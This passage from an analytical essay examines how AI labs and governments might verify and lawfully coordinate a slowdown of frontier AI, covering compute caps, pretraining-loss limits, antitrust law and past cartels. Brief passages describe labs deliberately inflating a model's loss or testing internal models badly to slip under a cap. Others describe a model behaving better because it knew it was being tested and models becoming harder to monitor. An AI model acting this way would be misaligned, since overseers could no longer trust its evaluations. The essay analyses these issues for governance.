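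- **November:** Bessent said that the countries would keep competing but share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

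None of these reported steps commits either country to a slower pace. The incident channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, and shared testing methods could help the two governments agree on how dangerous a model is.

The United States has tried to slow China directly. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), it tightened limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. Such limits can hold back Chinese research and widen the American lead. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a wider lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing.

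Wider agreements have so far left out the two main rivals or lacked force. The Next Web reported that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed it.

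On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. The UN generally can't override a powerful country's refusal, and Chatham House warns that the UN's need for consensus could limit any agreement to what the least willing member will accept.

### Where the two cases disagree

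Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends partly on how much danger racing adds. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control. By the essay's formula, a 10 percent chance would be enough to make the race a stag hunt if disaster were more than nine times as bad as winning was good. But the formula assumes no danger if both sides hold back. If AGI would be almost as dangerous at a slower pace, slowing down would avoid little of the risk. The surveys also covered researchers, not the leaders who would have to agree to a slowdown.

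Tan and Grace also disagree about how decisive winning would be. Tan assumes that the loser gets almost nothing, while Grace doubts that a future shaped by a foreign country would be much worse. In the RAND example with a shared cost of 1, raising the payoff for second place from 2 to 7 reduces the gain from racing alone from 2 to 0.75, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Chinese models have trailed American ones by months, which suggests that a lead in today's AI isn't decisive. A lead could matter much more if AI began to improve itself quickly or gave the leader a way to stop the follower from catching up.

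Each government's beliefs about the other can matter as much as the danger itself. Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same risks. But as with companies, a country that sees little danger will race whatever the other does, and in their model the other country will then race too. In the RAND example, both countries also race if each puts the shared cost at 3 but the United States wrongly thinks China puts it at 1. Talks that revealed China's real view could then slow both countries, if the United States had reason to believe China.

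A serious accident might change these beliefs faster than talks would. Chatham House suggests lasting international rules may emerge only after a crisis. Tan, however, expects the race to continue even after a large disaster short of extinction, because the winner would still take everything. In Abraham and colleagues' model, an accident could end the prisoner's dilemma if it convinced both governments that the shared harm was greater than the gain from racing alone. Each government would still need to know that the other had reached the same conclusion.

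## How could anyone check that a rival had slowed down?

Even if two rivals both want to slow down, each needs a way to check whether the other has. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, restraint fails if cheating stays hidden for too long. An agreement could limit a lab's computing power, the share of that power used for research, the capability of the models inside the lab, or the capability of the models it sells.

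Released models are the easiest to check, because anyone can buy access and test them, but they may be well behind a lab's best. Anthropic's strongest public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4 on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. An internal model from November 2026 scored 186.3, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese trade report. That 6.9-point gap is wider than the 4.7-point gap between Fable 5, from June, and Fable 5.1, from August. A limit on releases would also leave out the models a lab uses for its own research.

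### Counting chips and data centres

Large data centres are hard to hide. The Continuations blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, written before the September summit, proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data-centre capacity each may build. The checks would resemble those of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each country would declare its data centres above a gigawatt, which satellites can find by their size and heat. Inspectors would account for advanced chips as they now account for nuclear material, and could visit a site at short notice.

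Gan's model assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of computing power. In this model, a one-year freeze would leave labs with a quarter of the computing power and half the research speed they would otherwise have had. A limit on electricity alone would be looser, since newer chips do more computation with the same amount of electricity.

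Better algorithms weaken any fixed cap on computing power. If they cut the computing power needed for a given capability by two thirds every year, then after two years a lab that stayed within the cap could build a model that would originally have needed nine times as much.

This is already a problem for laws that target large training runs. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than that to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic now favours a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, although McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals.

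A data centre drawing far less than a gigawatt could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, roughly the figures for Nvidia's H100. Then 30,000 chips could finish the run in 96 days using 42 megawatts, about 4 percent of a gigawatt, and inspectors who visited only the largest sites would miss it.

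*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a short forum post, calls this very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. One such plan would let labs publish their algorithms, on the assumption that inspectors were watching every group of chips large enough to exploit them. A reply points out that McCandlish's statement covers only most of the year's Claude models, so the strongest may have used more computing power.

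Total computing power still matters, because labs also need large amounts of it for experiments and for generating training data. A limit on the total computing power a lab owns would therefore slow it more reliably than a limit on any single training run.

### Auditing what the chips are doing

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting research effort directly. Each company would log every job run on its chips, including the chip-hours used, who ran it, and the model and data involved. The company would then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, and publish the totals for auditors to check. In the paper's example, a lab uses 66 percent of its computing power for capability research without pacing and 20 percent with it.

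Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method wouldn't withstand a company determined to cheat. They estimate that with further measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent. If a lab had promised to use only 20 percent of its computing power for research but secretly used another 6 percent, Gan's square-root rule implies that its research would go about 14 percent faster than allowed, which rivals might tolerate.

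The same error would defeat a much stricter agreement. The common rule that maximises joint profit in Gan's model allows labs to spend only 0.06 percent of their computing power on capability research, so hidden research could be a hundred times the permitted amount. Auditors would also have to decide what counts as capability research, because a project to make a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, might improve both its safety and its usefulness.

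### OpenAI's proposal to limit capability

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree to limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

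They suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. Labs usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the pretraining loss, which is lower when the model predicts better. Labs measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text.

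OpenAI's chief scientist had made the case for this measure eight days earlier, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argues that most AI methods draw on intelligence that comes from learning to predict, so progress in prediction is the thing to track. Perplexity sums up broad ability in one number and doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as ordinary benchmarks. A lab can also measure it before the later stages of training, which may carry risks of their own.

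The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI doesn't say where that limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that crossed it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the plan as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if labs have to prove their safeguards first, but nobody has yet defined what would count as proof.

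Choosing the number would be difficult because the pace of progress on this scale has changed so much. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, finds that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. OpenAI's latest public model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a loss of 0.761, and an internal model from November has a loss of 0.732. That difference of 0.029 would have taken 16 months to achieve at the old rate and takes about two at the new one.

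Different labs' scores aren't comparable yet either. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237, but Anthropic measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so this doesn't mean that the model predicts text better than Astra. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could fix this fairly easily by testing every lab's models on the same text.

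### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures, praised OpenAI for sharing its figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

The first is that loss misses what a model learns after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the next stage, a lab rewards a model for good answers, for instance to problems in mathematics or programming. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the comparison Kaplan draws from OpenAI's losses and Anthropic's capability scores:

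| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A cap of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

Other evidence supports Kaplan here. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, around when labs turned to reinforcement learning, while OpenAI's loss was still falling slowly. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, though they are almost three years apart.

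Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52 percent as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. If that holds for the leading labs, an advance that now takes a year would take about 23 months under a cap, with a range of 16 to 34 months. Labs under a cap would probably put more effort into the later stages of training, so the real slowdown could be smaller. Larsen and colleagues think a lab could plausibly build a superhuman AI researcher from today's pretrained models by improving only those later stages.

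Kaplan's second drawback is that labs could make their loss look worse on purpose. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to a letter that appears in real text. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might not notice a small change to the last phase of pretraining, or agree that it was cheating. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so such changes cost a lab almost nothing. But to lower its score on a broad test of finished models, a lab would have to sell a worse product or lie. That safeguard is weaker for internal models, which have no customers, because a lab could test them badly.

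The third drawback is that a cap on pretraining could push labs towards smaller base models and heavier reinforcement learning. Kaplan argues that this may be less safe, because a model under strong pressure to earn rewards will exploit any flaw in how a lab assigns them. 机器之心 reports Anthropic's misalignment scores for four models that went through later training together. The scores, where lower is better, fall steadily from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Four models from one company are weak evidence, and Kaplan concedes that Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested, which may be the only reason it behaved better.

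OpenAI has a safety reason of its own for limiting pretraining. It found that, as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitoring models to improve too. The two labs therefore disagree about which stage of training is more dangerous to leave unlimited, and neither has published a direct test.

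Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also measure the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Both companies have promised to allow each lab to have outside evaluators working inside it, who would check models that nobody else can use. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Evaluators could check this too if they knew when training ended and which models the researchers used afterwards, information that Dean and Larsen's logs could supply.

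A cap on perplexity also lets unused discoveries pile up. If labs keep finding better training methods but can't use them in a larger model, a lab that breaks the agreement can jump ahead, so the temptation to cheat grows each month. Thieves could also pass the methods to a rival outside the agreement. Larsen and colleagues would like to limit research on pretraining methods as well, but they support the cap even without that limit, because a delay is useful unless the later catch-up loses more time than the cap gained.

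### Does seeing a rival's progress make a race safer?

All of these checks reveal something about a lab to its competitors, and theorists disagree about whether that helps. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams usually take more risks when they know one another's capabilities, but Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) trace the first result to the assumption that even the tiniest lead guarantees a win. They instead let the chance of winning depend on the size of the lead and on *m*, the decisiveness of the race. One common formula for this chance is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*md*</sup>), where *d* is a lab's lead. With a lead of 0.1, a lab wins 99 percent of the time if *m* is 50, but only 62 percent if *m* is 5. In Armstrong and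 colleagues' model, *m* is infinite.

Information about a rival's progress can then reduce or increase a lab's reason to take risks, depending on whether it reveals a wide gap or a close race. Suppose *m* is 5 and a lab can gain 0.1 in performance by cutting its safety work. If the lab learns that it is level with its rival, the cut raises its chance of winning from 50 to 62 percent. If it learns that it is 0.5 ahead, the cut raises its chance only from 92 to 95 percent, and if it learns that it is 0.5 behind, from 8 to 12 percent.

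Emery and colleagues find that the danger from close races dominates only when races are very decisive. In less decisive races, public knowledge of capabilities is usually safer than private knowledge, because a lab that can't see its rival's capabilities keeps taking risks in case the race is close.

In models where the loser's AI can cause a disaster as well as the winner's, the race is more dangerous than when only the winner's can, whatever the labs know. Losers tend to be the weaker labs, which cut more corners, and each lab has a reason to free-ride on the other's precautions.

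The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, shows how not knowing a rival's progress can speed up a race. Some of its physicists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Edward Teller privately urged a delay for more calculations. Emery and colleagues argue that the project pressed on partly because of uncertainty about Germany's progress. But they note that it kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose, so better information about a rival doesn't guarantee restraint.

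In both Armstrong and colleagues' model and this one, each side chooses its level of safety only once, so a side that knows its rival's capability can judge how close the race is but can't use that knowledge to punish cheating. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can retaliate once they see a rival speed up. The theories conflict less than they seem to, because the first two models are about learning a rival's position before a race, while Fudenberg and Koh's is about catching a rival that breaks an agreement.

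Published loss curves mostly show how far along a lab is. Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI's figures give competitors a clearer picture of its progress, which could intensify the race if the labs are close and expect a small lead to be decisive. An evaluator inside a lab could instead report only whether the lab had stayed below an agreed limit. Rivals who trusted the evaluator could then detect cheating without learning exactly how far ahead or behind they were. This would be harder between the United States and China. Chatham House expects China to refuse inspections that expose its model weights. Inspectors can measure a data centre's power supply without seeing any weights, but they would learn much less about what the lab had built.

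## Would an agreement between companies to slow down be legal, and whom would it serve?

Even if labs could verify that their rivals were slowing down, an agreement to do so might be illegal. Competition (antitrust) law bars rivals from agreeing to compete less, and a pact to delay better models looks like such an agreement, whatever its purpose. The law pushes towards faster development because it can block the binding promises that would get labs out of a prisoner's dilemma. It also protects customers from companies that use safety as an excuse to charge more or invent less.

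### Why a pause looks like a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, are illegal *per se*, which means that courts condemn them without considering any justification. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

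Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could treat a coordinated pause as a limit on output. Labs that agree to pause keep new models off the market, much as oil producers keep oil off it when they agree to pump less. If the per se rule applied, the labs would lose no matter how strong their evidence of danger was.

Courts sometimes decline to treat an agreement between competitors as automatically illegal, as Felstead explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). In a 1984 case about American college sports, the Supreme Court used the rule of reason because teams can't offer games at all unless they agree on some rules. The comparison doesn't help labs much, since they already sell models without a pact. They could argue instead that courts have too little experience with safety pauses to condemn them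 automatically.

### Would a safety purpose count as a defence?

A safety argument could fail even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned its members from competing on price. The association argued that price competition would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", which is based on the assumption that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks courts are unlikely to accept that competition itself is too dangerous for one industry.

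Labs would have a better chance of defending an agreement to slow down if they argued that testing gives customers a more reliable product, because that is a benefit within the market. An antitrust court might give little weight to preventing a catastrophe, the strongest reason for slowing down, because much of that benefit would go to people who buy nothing from the labs.

Felstead concedes that a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause that begins only when a model fails a safety test. A company's lawyers still have to consider the damages if the court isn't lenient, because private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses. If a six-month delay made each of 50 million subscriptions worth $2 a month less, the loss would be $600 million and the damages $1.8 billion. Any one of the labs could have to pay the whole amount, because US law holds each member of a conspiracy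 responsible for all the harm the conspiracy causes.

In September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of other subscribers. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they allege that the companies made an illegal deal, largely on 12 September. Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace came out that day, and Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis all publicly agreed with it.

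The plaintiffs will have to show that these replies amounted to an agreement, and a chief executive can praise a rival's essay without promising to do anything. They also cite the July statement by lab employees, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The statement seems to be weak evidence because it asked for government support, and US law generally lets competitors lobby together, even for rules that would reduce competition. The plaintiffs accept that each company can legally slow down on its own.

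Public offers to slow down carry some legal risk even if no rival accepts. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, can act against an invitation to collude. In 2006 it settled such a case with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to describe terms for ending a price war.

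### How European law differs

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its list of examples includes agreements that limit "technical development", so the ban covers a pact to slow research. Companies can be fined up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover.

Unlike the American per se rule, Article 101 lets companies defend any agreement by its benefits. They must show that it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the gain, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. An agreement covering every frontier lab would have trouble meeting the last condition. The EU's antitrust chief also seems to think competition reduces AI risk, judging by the headline of Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates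 Risk*.

### Four designs for a pause

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which a lab stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other labs then stop work on similar models until researchers have investigated the danger and put precautions in place. They described four versions, and Felstead considers how US antitrust law would treat each one.

| Version | What the labs do | Antitrust risk |
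|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each lab decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Labs sign a contract to notify one another and pause | High, because it may be illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Each lab signs separately with the same auditor, and pauses if its own or a rival's model fails | Uncertain, because one lab's failure still limits another's output |
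| Pausing requirement | Labs obey a law that orders them to pause | None |

A pact between the labs will hold only if it has clear commitments, inspections and penalties. Felstead points out that these same features would help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement. Records of a lab's compliance, kept to reassure its rivals, would also be evidence of the agreement in court.

Labs could avoid this problem if they slowed down without a contract. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can keep to a slower pace by watching each other and responding, and US courts don't treat parallel behaviour as a conspiracy when each company decides for itself. But the model also has an equilibrium in which both firms race. The obvious way for firms to move from racing to the slower pace is to talk about it, which creates the legal risk.

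OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing. But assisting a rival would require the rival's consent, and Felstead thinks a court might then treat the arrangement as an agreement to restrict output.

### Which kinds of cooperation are safer?

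Most cooperation on safety doesn't limit what anyone sells. Labs can test one another's models, report accidents and near misses, share methods for making models behave as intended, or build models together for use in tests. Felstead expects most such work to survive the rule of reason. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models.

Giving a rival access to unreleased models is less certain to be legal, because it can reveal what a lab will launch and when. Even if the labs meant well, they couldn't, without legal danger, pay for research by agreeing on a minimum price for their most carefully tested models, or agree that one would serve businesses and the other consumers.

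Labs have cooperated despite legal doubts when they had a strong commercial reason. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information to detect distillation by outsiders. They did this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, although they were unsure how much the law let them share.

The legally safer forms of cooperation don't slow capability research directly. If they make each AI system less dangerous, they could lead labs to speed up, as better safety research does in Gan's model.

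### What could Congress or the agencies do?

Congress could order labs to stop when a model crosses a danger threshold. Labs that stopped to obey the law would not be conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. Felstead considers such a law the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

A narrower option is to amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. That law requires courts to judge research joint ventures under the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government can limit damages to the actual loss. In the subscription example, the limit would cut the labs' damages from $1.8 billion to $600 million. But the Act doesn't protect agreements to restrict output, so Congress would have to add an exception for safety pauses. Felstead suggests limiting the exception to specific dangers and requiring the process to be open, temporary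 and subject to review.

Another model is a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaching antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for AI companies exchanging "information or assistance" about the risks of frontier models. It would protect a lab that warned its rivals about a dangerous capability, but might not protect the rivals if they promised to stop training in response.

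Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already allows companies to make voluntary agreements for national defence with the president's approval, and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. Using it for a slowdown would require a president who wanted one, and Fortune reports that Trump rejected the companies' calls for regulation. At one stage in 2026, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

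The Justice Department and the FTC could act without Congress by explaining which agreements they would challenge. In December 2024, they withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. In February 2026, they opened an inquiry into new guidelines and accepted comments until 21 May, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026).

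Reviving the old guidelines wouldn't be enough to protect a pact to slow frontier AI. Their "safety zone" covered companies with no more than 20 percent of a market between them, or joint research that had at least three independent rivals. A pact would have to include nearly every frontier developer, so it would fail both tests. In its *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment* (2026), the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz asks that new safe harbours also depend on market power, which would probably exclude the largest labs.

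A lab can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to sue over a proposed agreement. Felstead saw no legal barrier to such a request in 2025, but no lab seemed to have made one. The department might refuse to say what it would do, which would leave the lab more exposed than before it asked. Even a favourable letter doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.

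Officials have given labs little encouragement. In April, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said he was open to "creative solutions" but would keep cracking down on unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*. By autumn the administration was calling the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

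Antitrust specialists were still asking for guidance in November. Most contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance or a review letter would help. One doubted that agencies should ever weigh safety against lost competition, since that would invite companies to cite every other social goal too.

Labs may need less legal permission to work together on safety than the antitrust debate implies. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes already allow collective safety work, and Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an exemption before it starts. Antitrust law is an obstacle to a binding pause, but a lab that didn't want to slow down could also use it as an excuse.

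### Carmakers who held back together

One contributor to the Chamber's survey warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety". Carmakers have twice been accused of jointly holding back a technology that protected the public.

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to delay devices that reduce air pollution from cars. The companies had agreed to share patents on these devices without royalties, and had allegedly agreed to install them only on a date acceptable to all of them. They settled later that year without admitting guilt, and accepted a court order forbidding any such conspiracy.

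The carmakers' free sharing of patents removed the reward for inventing a better device first. In Gan's model, immediate publication does the same to AI labs, but it slows a dangerous technology, whereas the carmakers' agreement allegedly slowed the remedy for a danger.

Delay was profitable for the carmakers because a device added to the cost of each car, while the benefit of cleaner air went mostly to people other than the buyer. The delay also depended on nobody else proving that the devices worked. The companies had told California that they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved four devices from independent manufacturers, which made controls compulsory a year earlier. The carmakers then met the earlier date with their own technology.

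In the second case, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million in July 2021 for colluding with Daimler over diesel cars between 2009 and 2014. The cars cleaned their exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue, and using more of it could clean the exhaust better. The companies agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and shared information about how much fluid their cars would use. The Commission found that they had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required but had agreed not to compete on this.

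A larger tank takes up space and adds cost, and few drivers would have paid extra for cleaner exhaust. But if one company had advertised much cleaner cars, the others might have had to follow, and the agreement removed that risk. It didn't involve prices, and the Commission had never before fined a cartel solely for restricting technical development.

Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million by reporting the cartel. Such leniency puts the members of an illegal agreement in a prisoner's dilemma, since the first to confess escapes the fine. A lab that regretted joining an unlawful slowdown could do the same.

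In both cases, the carmakers delayed emissions controls that their customers would hardly pay for, and other people breathed the fumes. An agreement to slow AI capability would instead delay the product that labs' customers most want, and it would make other people safer if the danger is real. The labs would lose sales, though they might still gain overall if spacing out their releases saved them enough in development costs.

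The carmaker cases are a closer match for an agreement about safety work itself. If labs agreed to test every new model for at least four weeks, a cautious lab could still test for eight and advertise it. If they also agreed that nobody would test for longer than four weeks, they would be doing roughly what the German carmakers did. The Commission told the carmakers that they could agree on some things, such as a standard AdBlue filler neck. Common tests for AI models could be similarly harmless if each lab remained free to exceed them.

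### Does a slowdown protect the companies that ask for it?

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion, and that he argued the companies want barriers to entry that will "insulate their incumbency from challenge". Economists use the term "regulatory capture" when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage.

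With both regulation and an exemption, the established labs could slow down together and be safe from new competitors. With regulation alone, they would still have to compete with one another, and if they had only the exemption, a newcomer could take their customers while they held back.

The subtitle of the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* puts the charge more bluntly, saying that Amodei's "doomsday fears conveniently crush his competition". Hanley and Rao (2026), who favor stronger antitrust enforcement, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, although they also propose a way to structure safety talks.

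Regulation can favour large companies even if nobody intends it to. Suppose compulsory testing costs each company $20 million a year. That is about 0.03 percent of revenue for a lab with $65 billion in revenue, but 20 percent for a start-up with $100 million. Anthropic has proposed compulsory testing for four kinds of risk, including biological weapons and loss of control. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance.

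The usual reply is that a company can benefit from a rule that the public also needs. For instance, compulsory drug trials protect patients, and drug companies profit from the trust the trials create. The investor David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, answered that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. This addresses the fear that rules would ruin the industry, but they could still shut out newcomers.

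Labs may also want relief from the pressure to keep up, as Bueno de Mesquita suggests. A lab with that motive wants its strongest rivals to slow down and has no particular reason to exclude small ones.

### How to tell protection from precaution

Whom a proposal would serve depends partly on its design. Suppose the leading lab's best model scores 100 on a capability measure and its closest rival's scores 90. A ceiling of 100 would let the rival catch up, ending the leader's advantage. A rule that lets every lab improve by 10 points a year would preserve the lead for as long as the rule lasts. Requiring a costly licence to train large models would hardly affect either lab, but might keep a third from entering. A leader that proposes the ceiling is harder to accuse of protecting itself than one that proposes the licence.

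It also matters whether a proposal binds the company making it more than its rivals. Anthropic says its preferred threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would affect it more than most of its rivals. But that threshold would also bring in smaller developers that the present one of 10<sup>26</sup> leaves out, so the proposal supports both interpretations. A lab would provide better evidence by following its own rule before anyone else had to, or by accepting heavier duties for companies with more computing power.

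The scope of the exemption companies seek is another clue to whom it would serve. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Law360 describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. Labs worried mainly about safety should be willing to accept an exemption that expires, excludes any discussion of prices and lets the government read the minutes.

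If the labs slowed down, their accounts would show what they did with the computing power they no longer used for capability research. A lab that moved it to safety work would be doing what it had promised, while one that cut its spending, raised its prices and kept the difference would look much more like a member of a cartel.

Share prices could provide a further test, now that Anthropic is publicly traded. If investors expect a new rule to keep competitors out, the established labs should gain value and their challengers should lose it when a government announces the rule. A rise in the labs' shares would be weak evidence by itself, because investors might think the rule had made a catastrophe less likely.

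## What have AI companies done when slowing down had a cost?

A call for a slowdown is weak evidence that a company would slow down, because a company that planned to race could make the same call. Actions that require a company to give something up are better evidence. In 2026, people at frontier labs signed a petition and wrote essays, which required little sacrifice. The labs also made promises that would require a sacrifice only if their rivals slowed down too. On a few occasions they held back training or a release, which was an immediate sacrifice.

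### What 1,386 employees asked for

The petition *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support international work on technical and regulatory tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories when the petition came out on 28 July, and the total later reached 1,386. Many were senior, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the lab Safe Superintelligence.

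Signing didn't commit any of them to slowing down. Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the petition didn't ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one.

Signatures can still help in a stag hunt, where each player holds back only if it expects the others to. John Schulman, chief scientist of the lab Thinking Machines, signed partly because the petition would help establish "common knowledge" that labs may need to coordinate, meaning that everyone knows this and knows that everyone else does too. But employees don't set a company's pace. Semafor reports that OpenAI and Anthropic backed the petition as companies. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, took the opposite side,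 even though Meta AI's chief scientist had signed.

### Two essays in September

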